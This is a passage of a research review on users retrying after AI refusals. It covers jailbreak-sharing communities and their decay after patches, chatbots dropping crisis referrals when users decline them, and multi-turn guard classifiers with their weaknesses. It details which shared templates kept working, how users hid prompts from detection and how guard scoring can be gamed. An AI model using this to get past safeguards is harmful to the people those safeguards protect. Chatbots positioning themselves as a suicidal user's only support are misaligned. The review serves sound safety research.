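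Explaining the purpose worked best, with replies covering 16.4 percentage points more of the checklist than the same model's average. Asking again with the purpose built in was almost as good, at 14.9 points above average. Replies to objections and plain rewordings were 7.1 points below average, but this figure pools the two, so it doesn't show how well rewording works alone. Karne's softer wordings were much more successful, though they went to a model that had not seen the blunt version first.

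### What happened to safety

Another language model scored every reply for harm from 1 to 5, where a score of 4 or more meant that the reply broke a general usage policy. On average, 13% of first replies reached that level. In conversations where the user revealed the purpose, 42% had at least one reply that did. The increase varied widely between models, from 7.9% to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next.

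Some of this increase comes from counting the worst of several replies, which gives a model more chances to give an unacceptable one. The worst score also rose in conversations without any clarification, though by less. The judge also had no instructions on how to treat a stated purpose, so it may have penalised answers that the original 21 people would have accepted in context.

Still, an initial refusal gave little lasting protection. When users later revealed their purpose, conversations that began with no useful help became about as harmful (3.0–3.3 for the worst reply) as those that began with a fairly full answer. A test that stops at the first reply would not detect this later harm.

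### The same words from an honest and a dishonest user

A model's reply depends on the text it receives, so Ben's message saying he had finished the detective novel would work just as well if David sent it without having finished the book.

Zheng and colleagues made their simulated users honest by giving them purposes that people had judged safe. Adding users who lie about their purpose would reveal little, because they would get the same replies if they sent the same text. A more useful step would be to regrade the existing replies for how much they would help someone with a harmful purpose. The harm score roughly measures this.

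An explanation can still be evidence if honest users are more likely to give it than dishonest ones. In terms of odds,

odds of honesty after the explanation = odds before × (share of honest users who give it ÷ share of dishonest users who give it)

Suppose a chatbot refuses 1,000 people, 50 of whom mean harm. Half of the 950 honest users explain why they asked, and 10% of the other 50 falsely give the same explanation in the same words. That makes 475 true explanations and 5 false ones, so about 1% of the people who explain mean harm, compared with 5% of everyone who was refused. If half of the dishonest users give the explanation, the share is 5% again, and the explanation no longer helps tell the two groups apart. If 90% of them do, the share rises to about 9%, so people who explain are more likely than average to mean harm. A justification that works can therefore lose its value as evidence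 of good intent once people with bad intentions learn to use it.

Questioning the user doesn't solve this problem, because the model usually has nothing to check the answers against. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), researchers asked several chatbots to devise a test for someone who claimed to be their developer. Some pointed out that they couldn't verify anyone's identity this way. Others wrote questions about supposedly internal details, although they had no record of the answers.

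A company can partly get around the difficulty by giving information that would do little harm even if the explanation were false. Zheng and colleagues' checklists follow this principle by leaving out items that would help with misuse. After clarifications, Claude Haiku 4.5 covered 30 percentage points more of the checklist than in its first reply, while its share of conversations with a harmful reply rose by only 4 points. Qwen3-Next's coverage rose by 45 points, but its share of conversations with a harmful reply rose by 56. Haiku was also less helpful overall, covering 50% of the checklist compared with 75% for Qwen3-Next. No kind of move increased help without also increasing the harm score.

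### Declining a referral to outside help

People can also weaken a safeguard without asking for anything prohibited. When someone tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, it will usually recommend a crisis line, a professional or a trusted person. California has required companion chatbots to make such referrals since January 2026. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the person declines the recommendation.

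In September 2026, they ran 150 scripted conversations with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation had three phases:

1. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts at one of three levels of severity, based on a standard clinical scale.
2. Each time the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined with the next of ten fixed messages. The phase ended when a reply no longer contained a referral, or after the tenth message.
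3. The user asked to change the subject and sent ten messages about medieval history, whatever the chatbot replied.

In the second phase, the user mostly said that they would rather keep talking to the chatbot or did not want to talk to anyone else. The messages were not hostile or manipulative.

All 2,550 conversations contained a referral, nearly always in the first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped making referrals after the first of ten messages declining one, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 messages. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first message in at least half of their conversations. Across all 17, 27% of conversations still contained a referral after the tenth message.

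Chatbots often stopped only temporarily, returning to the referral in 54% of conversations after the change of subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so least often (1.3%) and Gemini 3.7 Flash most often (99.3%). The severity of the disclosure affected this more than it affected persistence in the second phase. Referrals returned in 40% of conversations that began with the least severe disclosures and 68% of those that began with the most severe. In the second phase, chatbots continued through an average of 3.0 messages for the least severe disclosures and 4.3 for the most severe.

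The number of referrals only partly measures how well a chatbot responds. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety in every reply of the second phase and returned to the referral in 76% of conversations after the subject changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but asked about safety in only 2% of its second-phase replies. However, the chatbots that stopped recommending help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which conflicts with the aim of connecting the user with other people.

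Nepal and colleagues also compared five chatbots with their immediate predecessors, and every newer version stopped sooner. The averages for the two OpenAI models fell by about half, while the other changes were small. The study can't explain any of these changes.

The experiment can't establish that polite persistence switched the safeguard off, because it has no comparison group of users who kept talking without declining. A chatbot that has just given a crisis line's number might not repeat it in the next reply anyway. It is also unclear whether stopping is always a mistake. Nepal and colleagues consider dropping the subject after one "no" hard to justify, but they found repetition inadequate and leave open how long a chatbot should persist. The user never asks for prohibited content, so this isn't a filter gap in the usual sense.

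### Refusals repeated word for word

Repeating a refusal may also affect the user. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that word-for-word repetition leads to a dead end, where the user either escalates or withdraws. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't establish it.

The researchers created simulated users from 298 published dialogues, many of them about wrongdoing or moral conflicts, and ran each one with five chatbots (four small open models and GPT-4o). In one published example, the user has broken something in a shop and left without paying, and sees no reason to feel bad about it. Every simulated user took part in two versions of the conversation. In one, the researchers also told the simulator, stage by stage, to become more judgmental, then get angrier, then challenge the chatbot and finally withdraw, so these users were going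 to escalate and disengage whatever the chatbot said.

The version without staged instructions is a better test. The simulated users' anger stayed roughly flat in that version, even though chatbots got stuck in repeated, rigid refusals at least as often as in the version with them. These refusal loops occurred in 10% of GPT-4o's conversations in both versions. For one of the small models, they occurred in 62% of conversations without the staged instructions and 54% with them. In another published example, the chatbot refuses repeatedly and the conversation calms down.

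So the instructions, rather than the repeated refusals, probably caused most of the escalation. The averages could still hide an effect in the conversations that contained loops. To test for one, researchers would need to randomly vary the wording of the refusals and compare what real people sent next.

### Information or pressure

A retry can give a model new information or simply push for a different answer. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, models gave much more help after an explanation than after an objection or a plain rewording. This partly supports the idea that retries work by adding information, since objections should have worked about as well if persistence alone were enough.

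But this also rewards people for inventing explanations. Users who learn that explaining works and complaining rarely does will offer more explanations, whether or not they are true. Across all users, this selects for the messages that are hardest to judge from their text.

Referrals that users decline are harder to classify. A user's first "no" gives the chatbot new information about what the user wants, but later ones mostly repeat it. Chatbots could learn more by asking what makes it difficult to seek help. Nepal and colleagues found such a question in only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get outside help.

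The weight an explanation deserves depends on what would happen if it were false. A library can reasonably take Ben's word about the novel, since by lying he would only spoil the ending for himself. For instructions that could kill many people, even a rare lie may do too much harm. Treating every retry as pressure would avoid that risk but would also penalise honest users who are correcting a mistake.

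### What scripted users leave out

Simulated users can differ a lot from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing users with 451 real participants. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and showed too little realistic frustration, which made the AI agents look more successful. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap in tests of 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks.

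Zheng and colleagues fixed the order of the moves, which makes the experiment repeatable but also means that the researchers decide how often simulated users explain themselves and when they stop. In Kireyev's logs, only about one in seven refused conversations continued. The 60% average in the table is therefore what an honest user might get by staying and explaining, but most people who receive a mistaken refusal may never try this. Raters found most of the simulated messages natural, but they agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict.

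The referral script was even more rigid. It sent the next message declining help even when the chatbot had asked a question, so questions meant to understand the user rarely got a real answer. Real people may explain why they don't want a referral, or change their minds.

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals about refusals they had met while using chatbots for mental health support, and interviewed 16 of them, including six users. Some users wanted the chatbot to check what they meant before refusing. One preferred blunt refusals to subtle ones because she could tell that something she had said had triggered them, which is also useful feedback for anyone who wants to reword a request. Another was angry when the chatbot advised seeking help but later came to see the advice as right. One of the users who wanted to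 be asked first switched to Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT, which none of the scripted users could do.

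## How successful wordings spread in online communities

Unlike simulated users, who work alone, real users can copy a wording that worked for someone else, so thousands of people can end up using a phrasing that one person found by luck. The best record of such copying comes from people who get past filters on purpose and post their prompts online.

### Following prompts from site to site

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They classed 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, relying mostly on the tags that users had given their posts.

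Those tags were loose. Piet, Chow and colleagues (*JailbreaksOverTime*, 2025) later sorted the published data with keyword searches and manual checks, and kept only about 35% of the distinct "jailbreaks" as templates that a person could combine with any request. Many of the others were long role-play stories written to produce explicit fiction, and some were harmless. Such a story may still get past a filter, but it doesn't help much with other requests.

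Shen and colleagues looked for prompts that were copies of each other by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, for every pair. They linked the pairs that were similar enough, and an algorithm sorted the linked prompts into 131 groups. They call these groups "communities", but "families" is clearer because the groups consist of texts, not people. The method finds edited copies but misses prompts that reuse another prompt's idea in new words.

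About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared each of these small families on two sites or servers over 42 days. For the 11 larger families, the averages were 24 accounts, seven sites or servers and 208 days.

Prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. The best-known family surfaced on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and edited versions turned up on other forums and Discord about a month later. From September 2023, however, websites supplied more than 75% of the jailbreak prompts, and some new families were found mainly or only there. These dates record when somebody posted a prompt. People may have used it or shared it privately long before, so the 23 days is a rough guide to how fast wordings spread.

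Some users tried to slow the spread. One family of prompts that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the Discord comments, users explicitly asked others to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection.

### Did the best prompts spread furthest?

In comments under the posts, members of these communities often discussed whether a prompt worked. On JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, users voted prompts up or down according to their results, and the site listed the most popular first. Voting selected the successful wordings and the site preserved them, so a newcomer could use the top one without trying any others.

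Selection for effective prompts seems to have been weak, though. Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the large families on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT at the time. They combined each prompt with 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's policy restricted, and asked each question five times. The model answered 68.5% of the time with these prompts and 64.4% of the time with 129 prompts from the smaller families. The researchers suggest that prompts spread widely because they work, but the widely copied ones were barely better than those that hardly anyone copied. The widely copied prompts may just have appeared earlier or been easier to find.

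A few persistent users can keep a wording in circulation, even though most people who share jailbreaks do so only once. Of the 803 accounts that shared any, 632 posted a single time, and only 28 kept posting for more than 100 days. Those 28 shared about nine prompts each. The most active user shared 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted their prompts from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

### When a shared prompt stops working

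OpenAI kept updating GPT-3.5, so Shen and colleagues repeated their test on two later versions. The table shows how often each version answered the restricted questions.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question alone | With a prompt from a large family | With a prompt from a smaller family |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

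The figures in the first column are high because the model rarely refused some topics, such as political lobbying. On illegal activity, the March version answered only 5% of the questions when they were asked alone and 52% when they were asked with a shared prompt.

By November, pasting in a typical shared prompt worked much worse than simply asking. The new version refused even to add one and one when the sum came with one of the failed prompts, so it was evidently reacting to the template rather than the request. The researchers infer that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard. They can't say whether OpenAI had collected the prompts from the same forums, but it could have.

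Three prompts from the smaller families still got past the safeguard more than 80% of the time. Automatically altering the failed prompts also raised the average success rate of the large families from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. So the safeguard stopped the known prompts better than it stopped altered versions of them. People who only copy prompts can't take advantage of this until somebody else makes the alterations.

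A widely shared prompt may no longer work, because old posts stay online and their view counts can keep rising after the wording has failed. If a prompt works for 69% of those who receive it, each successful user has to pass it to about two people to keep it spreading. At 10%, each has to pass it to about ten. Any count of shared prompts, members or downloads overstates how many working prompts a community has retained, unless someone has retested them on the current model.

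Nobody seems to have repeated this before-and-after test with community prompts on the models of 2026. Tests of other jailbreaks mostly point the same way:

- *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 published attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that newer models in the same family were generally less vulnerable.
- *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that most of the 28 jailbreaks it studied do not defeat current production classifiers.
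- In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed templates were the least successful of four kinds of attack.

Fixed templates are the easiest wordings to copy. An attacker who adapts to each reply does better, but that skill is harder to pass on than a text.

Patches also push the communities to change their wordings, though perhaps slowly. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from early 2023. Without retraining, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained it every week on its own labels instead of new human ones, it missed 0.3% overall and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages. This suggests that most new shared wordings closely resemble old ones. But the researchers simulated about three-quarters of the jailbreak traffic in this test by drawing prompts from JailbreakChat's list, assuming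 that novices pick prompts with many votes and experienced users pick those gaining votes fastest. The slow drift partly reflects that assumption and the reliance on one website.

None of this protects a model that people download and run themselves. The company that made it can't patch their copies, so a wording that works on them keeps working.

### Discord and the move out of public view

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) is the main source of evidence from after 2023. Between January and May 2025, the researchers' software monitored Discord, Reddit, the code-sharing site GitHub, Twitter and some security forums. It searched posts for 127 terms related to attacks on language models, and a language model then filtered the matches for relevance, leaving 352 candidates. The researchers removed unreadable files and near-duplicates, which left 198 prompts, including 85 (42.9%)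 from Discord and 62 from Reddit.

The paper describes the Discord prompts as "first-seen" there, but its design can't establish where a prompt began. The data was collected at a single point in time, and the software recorded where it had found each prompt. Removing near-duplicates also removed the copies that would have shown a prompt spreading. The paper's diagram of a jailbreak travelling from forums to GitHub, Discord, Twitter and Reddit is a hypothetical example. The system could retest prompts after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, which would measure decay directly, but the study did not include those retests.

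Gasmi and colleagues altered each prompt in 71 ways and sent the variants to nine commercial models. Overall, 2.0% of attempts produced harmful content, with rates ranging from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Prompts from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub. Within the Claude family, the newer models produced harmful content more often than the older ones, so a new release doesn't always make shared prompts less effective.

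The 2% success rate is hard to interpret. It is an average that includes altered prompts, and the alterations may have broken some that worked as posted. Another 44.9% of replies were partial or ambiguous, and a less strict judge might have counted some as successes. The paper later gives success rates of 11% for low-risk prompts and 17% for moderate-risk ones, from 22,152 tests in total. These rates can't average to 2%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Even at the higher rates, most attempts with a community prompt failed. It is unknown whether the prompts once worked and then stopped working, or never worked.

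Public forums probably show less of this activity than they used to. *JailbreakHunter* (2024) already described discussions of jailbreaks as more covert and harder to find. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had 13,500 members in 2023, when Shen and colleagues collected their data. The technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the forum had more than 229,000 members when Reddit banned it in December 2025, and that displaced users were filling Discord servers. A ban like this makes prompts harder for casual users to come across and for companies and researchers to collect.

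The 2026 research on communities is mostly about crime. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that most AI users there used ordinary commercial products, and that low-skilled newcomers got little out of AI compared with ready-made scripts. They think others have overstated the role of jailbroken models as hacking instructors, because newcomers to these forums value the company and the identity as much as the knowledge. They also found encouraging signs that safeguards were limiting new harms. Some sellers now offer models without filters, so their customers have no need to trade wordings. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reports on one such subscription service, which can write malware.

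### Are jailbreaks more complicated than ordinary messages?

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) tested whether jailbreaks are elaborate. If only elaborate prompts got past filters, even a large number of casual users would rarely find one, and nearly all the danger would come from a few experts and the people who copy them. The study gathered 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets, including WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and data from two contests at a hacking conference, and analysed a sample of 103,981. It measured the text in 12 ways, including length, variety of vocabulary, compressibility and reading difficulty.

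For each measure they calculated Cliff's delta. Take one message at random from each of two groups, say jailbreaks and ordinary conversations. Then

δ = P(the jailbreak message scores higher) − P(the jailbreak message scores lower)

A value of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and a value of 1 means that the jailbreak message always does. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016. If there are no ties, this means the jailbreak message scores higher 50.8% of the time.

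This kind of average can hide differences because positive and negative values cancel out. Three comparisons showed small effects, all between successful jailbreaks and ordinary conversations. Successful jailbreaks were longer (δ = 0.20, or 60% against 40%), had a less varied vocabulary (−0.18) and scored lower on the compression measure (−0.16). These may be one difference, since longer texts in the data also tended to score lower on the other two measures. The remaining 33 effects were negligible, so the cancelling doesn't change the result much.

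The study's definition of a jailbreak is a larger problem. Creo and colleagues deliberately ignored intent because they could not measure it reliably. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a toxicity classifier flagged both the user and the model, as an unsuccessful one if it flagged only the user, and as normal otherwise. A polite request that gets dangerous instructions is "normal" by this rule, and so are most of the indirect wordings that worked best in Karne's experiment. Explicit fiction that the user wanted counts as a jailbreak, as it does in the similar count for LMSYS-Chat-1M.

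Piet and colleagues' work on WildChat suggests how much the two definitions differ. They ran a sample of WildChat messages through an open model and read the 1,200 that drew toxic replies. Only 54 were jailbreaks. If the proportion is similar in Creo's data, that study mostly compared rude or sexual conversations with other conversations, so it is not surprising that the two groups were about equally complex.

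Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity and that human ingenuity limits what they can do. But users would also stay at that level if simple wordings were enough, because they would have little reason to write elaborate ones. Some evidence for this alternative comes from a contest described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), where some participants succeeded by just asking, although techniques raised the success rate. Encoding or disguising the text, which takes more technical effort than asking, had the lowest success rate of the seven families of techniques, at 9.4%.

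When filters get stricter, users should try harder if simple wordings had been enough before, but they can't if ingenuity is the limit. In WildChat, the models' replies became less toxic after an update in June 2023, while the complexity of users' messages stayed flat. This fits the ingenuity limit, but it fits just as well if most of these users were not trying to get past filters. By contrast, Shen and colleagues found that published jailbreak prompts grew longer over the year, with peaks in the three months when OpenAI released major updates. Longer prompts were not reliably more successful, though, so the extra length may have been wasted effort.

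Even if the limit is real, it applies to what a typical person invents, not what they copy. Creo and colleagues accept this, calling the balance fragile and warning that one sophisticated attack from a researcher could upset it once ordinary people start reusing the attack.

### From hobbyists to ordinary users

People who post jailbreaks work differently from people who reword a refused request. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), a user study, found that 39 of 46 novices tried the harmful request unchanged, usually as their first attempt, compared with only 11 of 46 experts. All of these plain requests failed. Most experts skipped them because they knew what would happen. A hobbyist may therefore never get the refusal that an ordinary user reacts to, in which case the hobbyist's prompt is not a retry.

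The most direct link between the two groups comes from Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, who searched a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 for jailbreak prompts that were circulating online. They found many exact copies, with the seven most common prompts appearing 9,845 times from at most 1,297 network addresses. This shows retention in real traffic, since strangers elsewhere used wordings that people in the communities had written. They used them on average between four and 18 times per address, depending on the prompt.

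The 1,297 addresses are only about 0.6% of the 204,736 in the data, and the share would probably be lower on an ordinary product, given the users WildChat attracted. Counting rarer prompts would raise the figure. The most widely used prompt, from 531 addresses, had the lowest success rate, 16%, while the other six ranged from 38% to 71%. Zhao and colleagues counted a success when a classifier flagged the reply as toxic, so using a prompt to ask for something mild would count as a failure. Still, this is another sign that better-known prompts aren't more effective.

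Some of these users may have met a refusal and then looked for help, while others may have arrived with the prompt already copied. Grosse and Ebert found that very new and very long-standing chatbot users were the most likely to have tried to get around a refusal. That would fit a mixture of beginners and hobbyists, but the researchers did not ask where users got their wording.

There is even less evidence for the word-of-mouth sharing that Tian Pan describes. Researchers can recognise a copied template because it runs to hundreds of words (555 tokens on average in Shen's collection), too long for two people to write the same one by chance. They can't trace a short polite phrase this way, because if a thousand people say that a request is for a class, they may have learned it from each other, or each may have thought of it alone. Jailbreak forums offer little evidence either, since people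 who discover that a sentence of context gets them an answer have little reason to think of it as a jailbreak and post it there.

How wordings spread in the other direction, from ordinary users to the communities, is also mostly a guess. The 632 accounts that shared a jailbreak once might include people who stumbled on a gap and wanted to tell someone, but they might equally have been passing on a prompt from another site. Shen and colleagues call them amateurs, but the posts don't show how any of them got the wording.

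## Tests of guards that read the whole conversation

If a message contains only the claim that a request is for a class, a single-turn guard has almost no information for judging the request. A conversation-level guard can also use the user's earlier requests and any refusals by the model.

### What the earlier messages add

The refused request is probably the most useful part of the history. In Karne's tests, single-turn guards caught most blunt harmful requests but far fewer of the same requests in indirect wording. If someone sends the blunt version first and the indirect one after a refusal, a guard that reads both can use the first to interpret the second. How much this helps is unknown, because Karne sent each version separately.

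A guard can also measure how similar a new message is to the refused one, which helps it recognise a retry. It can detect a change of stated purpose, such as when a user says a request is for a chemistry class before the refusal and for a novel after it. And it can assess questions together when each looks harmless but their combined answers would provide something the policy prohibits.

All of these signs can have innocent explanations. Earlier messages are better evidence of what someone wants than of why they want it. For example, the library's chatbot had already refused Ben when he told it that he had finished the book. The history shows that he gave a reason once he needed one, but not whether the reason is true.

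### Transcripts and running scores

The most direct way to use the history is to give a classifier the full transcript each time, but this takes much more computation as the conversation grows. Most guard models compare every token with every other token, so doubling the transcript's length quadruples the comparisons. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, give the example of 24 messages with 256 tokens each, which take about 38 million comparisons per layer. Processing each message separately takes a twenty-fourth of that. Their detector does this first, then uses a smaller network to read the message summaries and look back at particular words where necessary. On 14,038 test conversations, it caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks, and 95.9% of its flags were correct. The second figure depends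 on how common jailbreaks are in the test data, so it doesn't apply to ordinary traffic.

A running score is cheaper still. The guard gives each message a score and combines the scores with a formula. Averaging is the obvious choice, but twenty messages that each score 0.4 have an average of 0.4, the same as a single one, so persistence adds nothing. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proposes this instead:

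score = peak + 0.45 × (suspicious messages ÷ all user messages) + 0.15 × (kinds of suspicion − 1)

The peak is the highest score of any single message. The last term applies only if there is at least one kind of suspicion, and the total can't exceed 1. The guard blocks the request if the total is 0.7 or above.

Suppose the library's guard gives 0.4 to a message that asks about a novel's ending and 0.3 to one that claims a special reason to know it. Ben asks about opening hours (0), renews his library card (0), asks who the murderer is (0.4) and, after the refusal, explains that he is asking for his reading group (0.3). A guard that scores only the last message gets 0.3 and lets it through. The average of all four scores is even lower, at 0.175. The running score is 0.4 + 0.45 × 2/4 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.775, so the guard blocks him. Without the two opening messages his score would be 1.0, because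 both remaining messages would count as suspicious. The formula works as Corll designed it, but here it counts Ben's truthful explanation as further evidence against him.

Corll adds a bonus of 0.2 when the scores of at least three messages in a row keep rising, and a bonus of 0.7 when at least three consecutive pairs of messages are near-copies. The second bonus is enough by itself to reach the threshold, so someone who pasted the same long question four times would be blocked even if the question were harmless. To find near-copies, the guard looks for shared runs of three words and ignores messages shorter than 20 tokens, so this bonus detects long re-rolls much better than it detects rephrasing. It would miss Clara, who sent one short question twice.

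The formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations. Nearly all the harmless ones were real chats from WildChat, so the false-positive rate is fairly informative. The attack results are less informative because Corll assembled almost all the attacks from sentences in a public collection of jailbreak prompts, grouped by the same kinds of suspicion that the guard looks for. When Corll raised the weight on persistence from 0.375 to 0.4, the share of attacks caught jumped from 77% to 90%, because a whole group with a peak of 0.3 reached the threshold. Scores from real conversations probably wouldn't cluster like that. The formula caught nothing in two outside collections of attacks that avoid suspicious phrases.

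### Anthropic's exchange classifier

Anthropic has the best-documented production system. Its earlier safeguard used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could make the prompt and the reply each look harmless when classified separately.

Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the reply as the model writes it, each time in the context of the conversation. This increased the safeguard's compute use by about 50%, so Anthropic added a first screen that needs little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to passing a request to a manager instead of declining it. In the final version, the screen is a probe, a simple formula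 applied to numbers that the model already computes as it writes. When the probe flags an exchange, the stronger classifier scores it too, and the system combines the two scores.

For each version, paid testers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method that worked for more than five of the eight counted as a "high-risk vulnerability".

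| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system needs about a fortieth of the computing power of the single exchange classifier, because the probe forwards only about 5.5% of traffic.

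The refusal rate is also low. For a month from 1 December 2025, the researchers ran the final system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. This was about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe had passed on, so the probe can be wrong very often without users noticing. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues counted every query that the system would have refused, so the false-positive rate could be somewhat lower. The 87% improvement in the announcement is relative to the first published version, which refused 0.38%. The reduction is about a third relative to the separate classifiers in the table.

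The evidence on robustness is limited, despite 1,736 hours of testing. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system, and none that worked for all eight questions. If the system were no better than the separate classifiers, they would have found about four in the same number of attempts, so finding only one could be luck. The bounty rules, the questions and the models behind the safeguards also changed between some of the tests. Experts outside the bounty programme found methods that worked for all eight questions against the two-stage version, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

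The experiment compared reading a prompt and its reply together with reading them separately. Its main limitation as evidence about retries is that it doesn't show how much the classifier gains from messages before the prompt, such as a request the model refused three turns ago. Paid testers looking for a universal method also have little in common with someone who rewords one question and gives up.

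### When length gives the answer away

Researchers often measure detectors with the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. A very high AUROC can mean that the detector relies on a shortcut in the data.

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, show how this happens. They had a small Llama model attack four models, including a copy of itself, in 7,525 simulated conversations. They then tried to predict which attacks would succeed from each conversation's path through a space of meanings, and reached an AUROC of 0.991. But an attack ended as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks ran to the eight-turn limit. The number of turns was therefore almost enough to predict the outcome. Removing the turn count from the data made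 no difference, because longer conversations also have longer paths.

When they kept only conversations that had reached six turns and cut them all to that length, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They estimate how much of the original result came from length by converting each AUROC into a distance *d* between the two groups, measured in standard deviations:

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The distance is 3.35 before the cut and 0.74 after it. If length and shape are independent and both normally distributed, their squared distances add, so shape accounts for 0.74² ÷ 3.35², or about 5%, and length for the other 95%.

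The remaining signal appears early, with an AUROC of 0.61 after two turns. Llama Guard 4 did no better than chance when given the first four turns, but the comparison is unfair because every conversation in the data was an attack, and guard models are built to recognise attacks, not to predict which ones will work. The data also contained no harmless chats, so it can't be used to measure a false-positive rate.

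The recorded conversations also leave out the retries. When a model refused, the attacking program could discard that exchange and try again with a reworded prompt, up to twice per attack. A detector trained on these conversations would not see the refusals that led to those retries, even though the attacks relied on rephrasing after a refusal.

The same shortcut exists in CoSafe, a public collection of attacks. In the version examined in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026), 750 gradual attacks have three user messages each and 1,050 other conversations have one each, so counting messages separates the two groups perfectly. On a real service, a detector that had learned this shortcut would flag people for having long conversations.

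### Detectors tested on conversations of equal length

Mishra and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by generating 1,200 artificial conversations with eight user messages each. Half were attacks and half were harmless conversations on matching topics. Their guard tracks how far the conversation has drifted from its starting point, how much sensitive information the model has revealed, and whether refusals are becoming rarer.

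A weighted sum of the three was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.60. When set to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged two-thirds of harmless conversations. A small neural network that also used details such as reply length reached an AUROC of 0.993. This fell to 0.829 when the researchers repeated the experiment with more varied wording, which suggests the network had partly learned the original templates. A version trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 both times.

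These signals don't suit retries very well. Someone who rewords a refused request stays on the same subject, so there is little drift. Refusals also become rarer in an honest conversation like Ben's, where the model declines once, gets an explanation and then answers.

The network ranked real conversations fairly well after training only on artificial data. It scored 0.919 on 750 attacks that the researchers describe as human-written and 222 harmless chats, all with three user messages. But at the threshold they had chosen using the artificial data, it caught only 21% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats.

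In another test, the results depended heavily on the threshold. The version that ignores the type of attack flagged all of 1,000 ordinary chats at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. The paper reports that the share of attacks caught rose from 90% to 100% at the higher threshold. That can't happen with the same model and the same conversations, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or come from a different test. This matters because the paper presents the higher threshold as ready for deployment.

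Reading the full transcript did not guarantee a better result. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both read it, and both scored above 0.99 on the artificial conversations. On the human-written attacks, Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997 while Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695.

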